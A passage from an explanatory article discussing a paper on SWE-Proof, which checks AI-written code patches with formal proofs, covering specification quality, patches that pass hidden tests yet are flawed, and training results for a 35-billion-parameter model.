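Part of the ten-point gain may come from a clearer task. The paper's checks rejected specifications that revealed how to fix the bug, but a precise description of the right behaviour still answers questions that a vague issue leaves open. The 56% figure is also uncertain. The paper reports elsewhere that 51% of specifications failed the audit on resolved tasks and 92% failed on unresolved ones. That would mean fewer than half passed overall, so the figures probably come from different sets of attempts.

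Proof caught mistakes that tests missed. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test had a flaw demonstrable with a counterexample. A proof-based reward could remove many of these false positives if someone supplied a good specification.

The proof also covers a model of the code, not the code that runs. *SWE-Proof* models only the changed code, in a form a checker can handle. It replaces the functions this code calls with assumptions, which are tested on many inputs but not proved. Other checks compare the model with the real patch, but no proof shows that the two match.

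The October experiments show how much this gap matters. After training on the *SWE-Proof* tasks, the 35-billion-parameter model proved every program in the test set. Ma and colleagues then trained it to repair the repository as well as write the proof. After this training, it resolved 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6%, and produced a complete proof in 88.1% of attempts. The projects' own tests provided both the training reward and the final score for the repairs.
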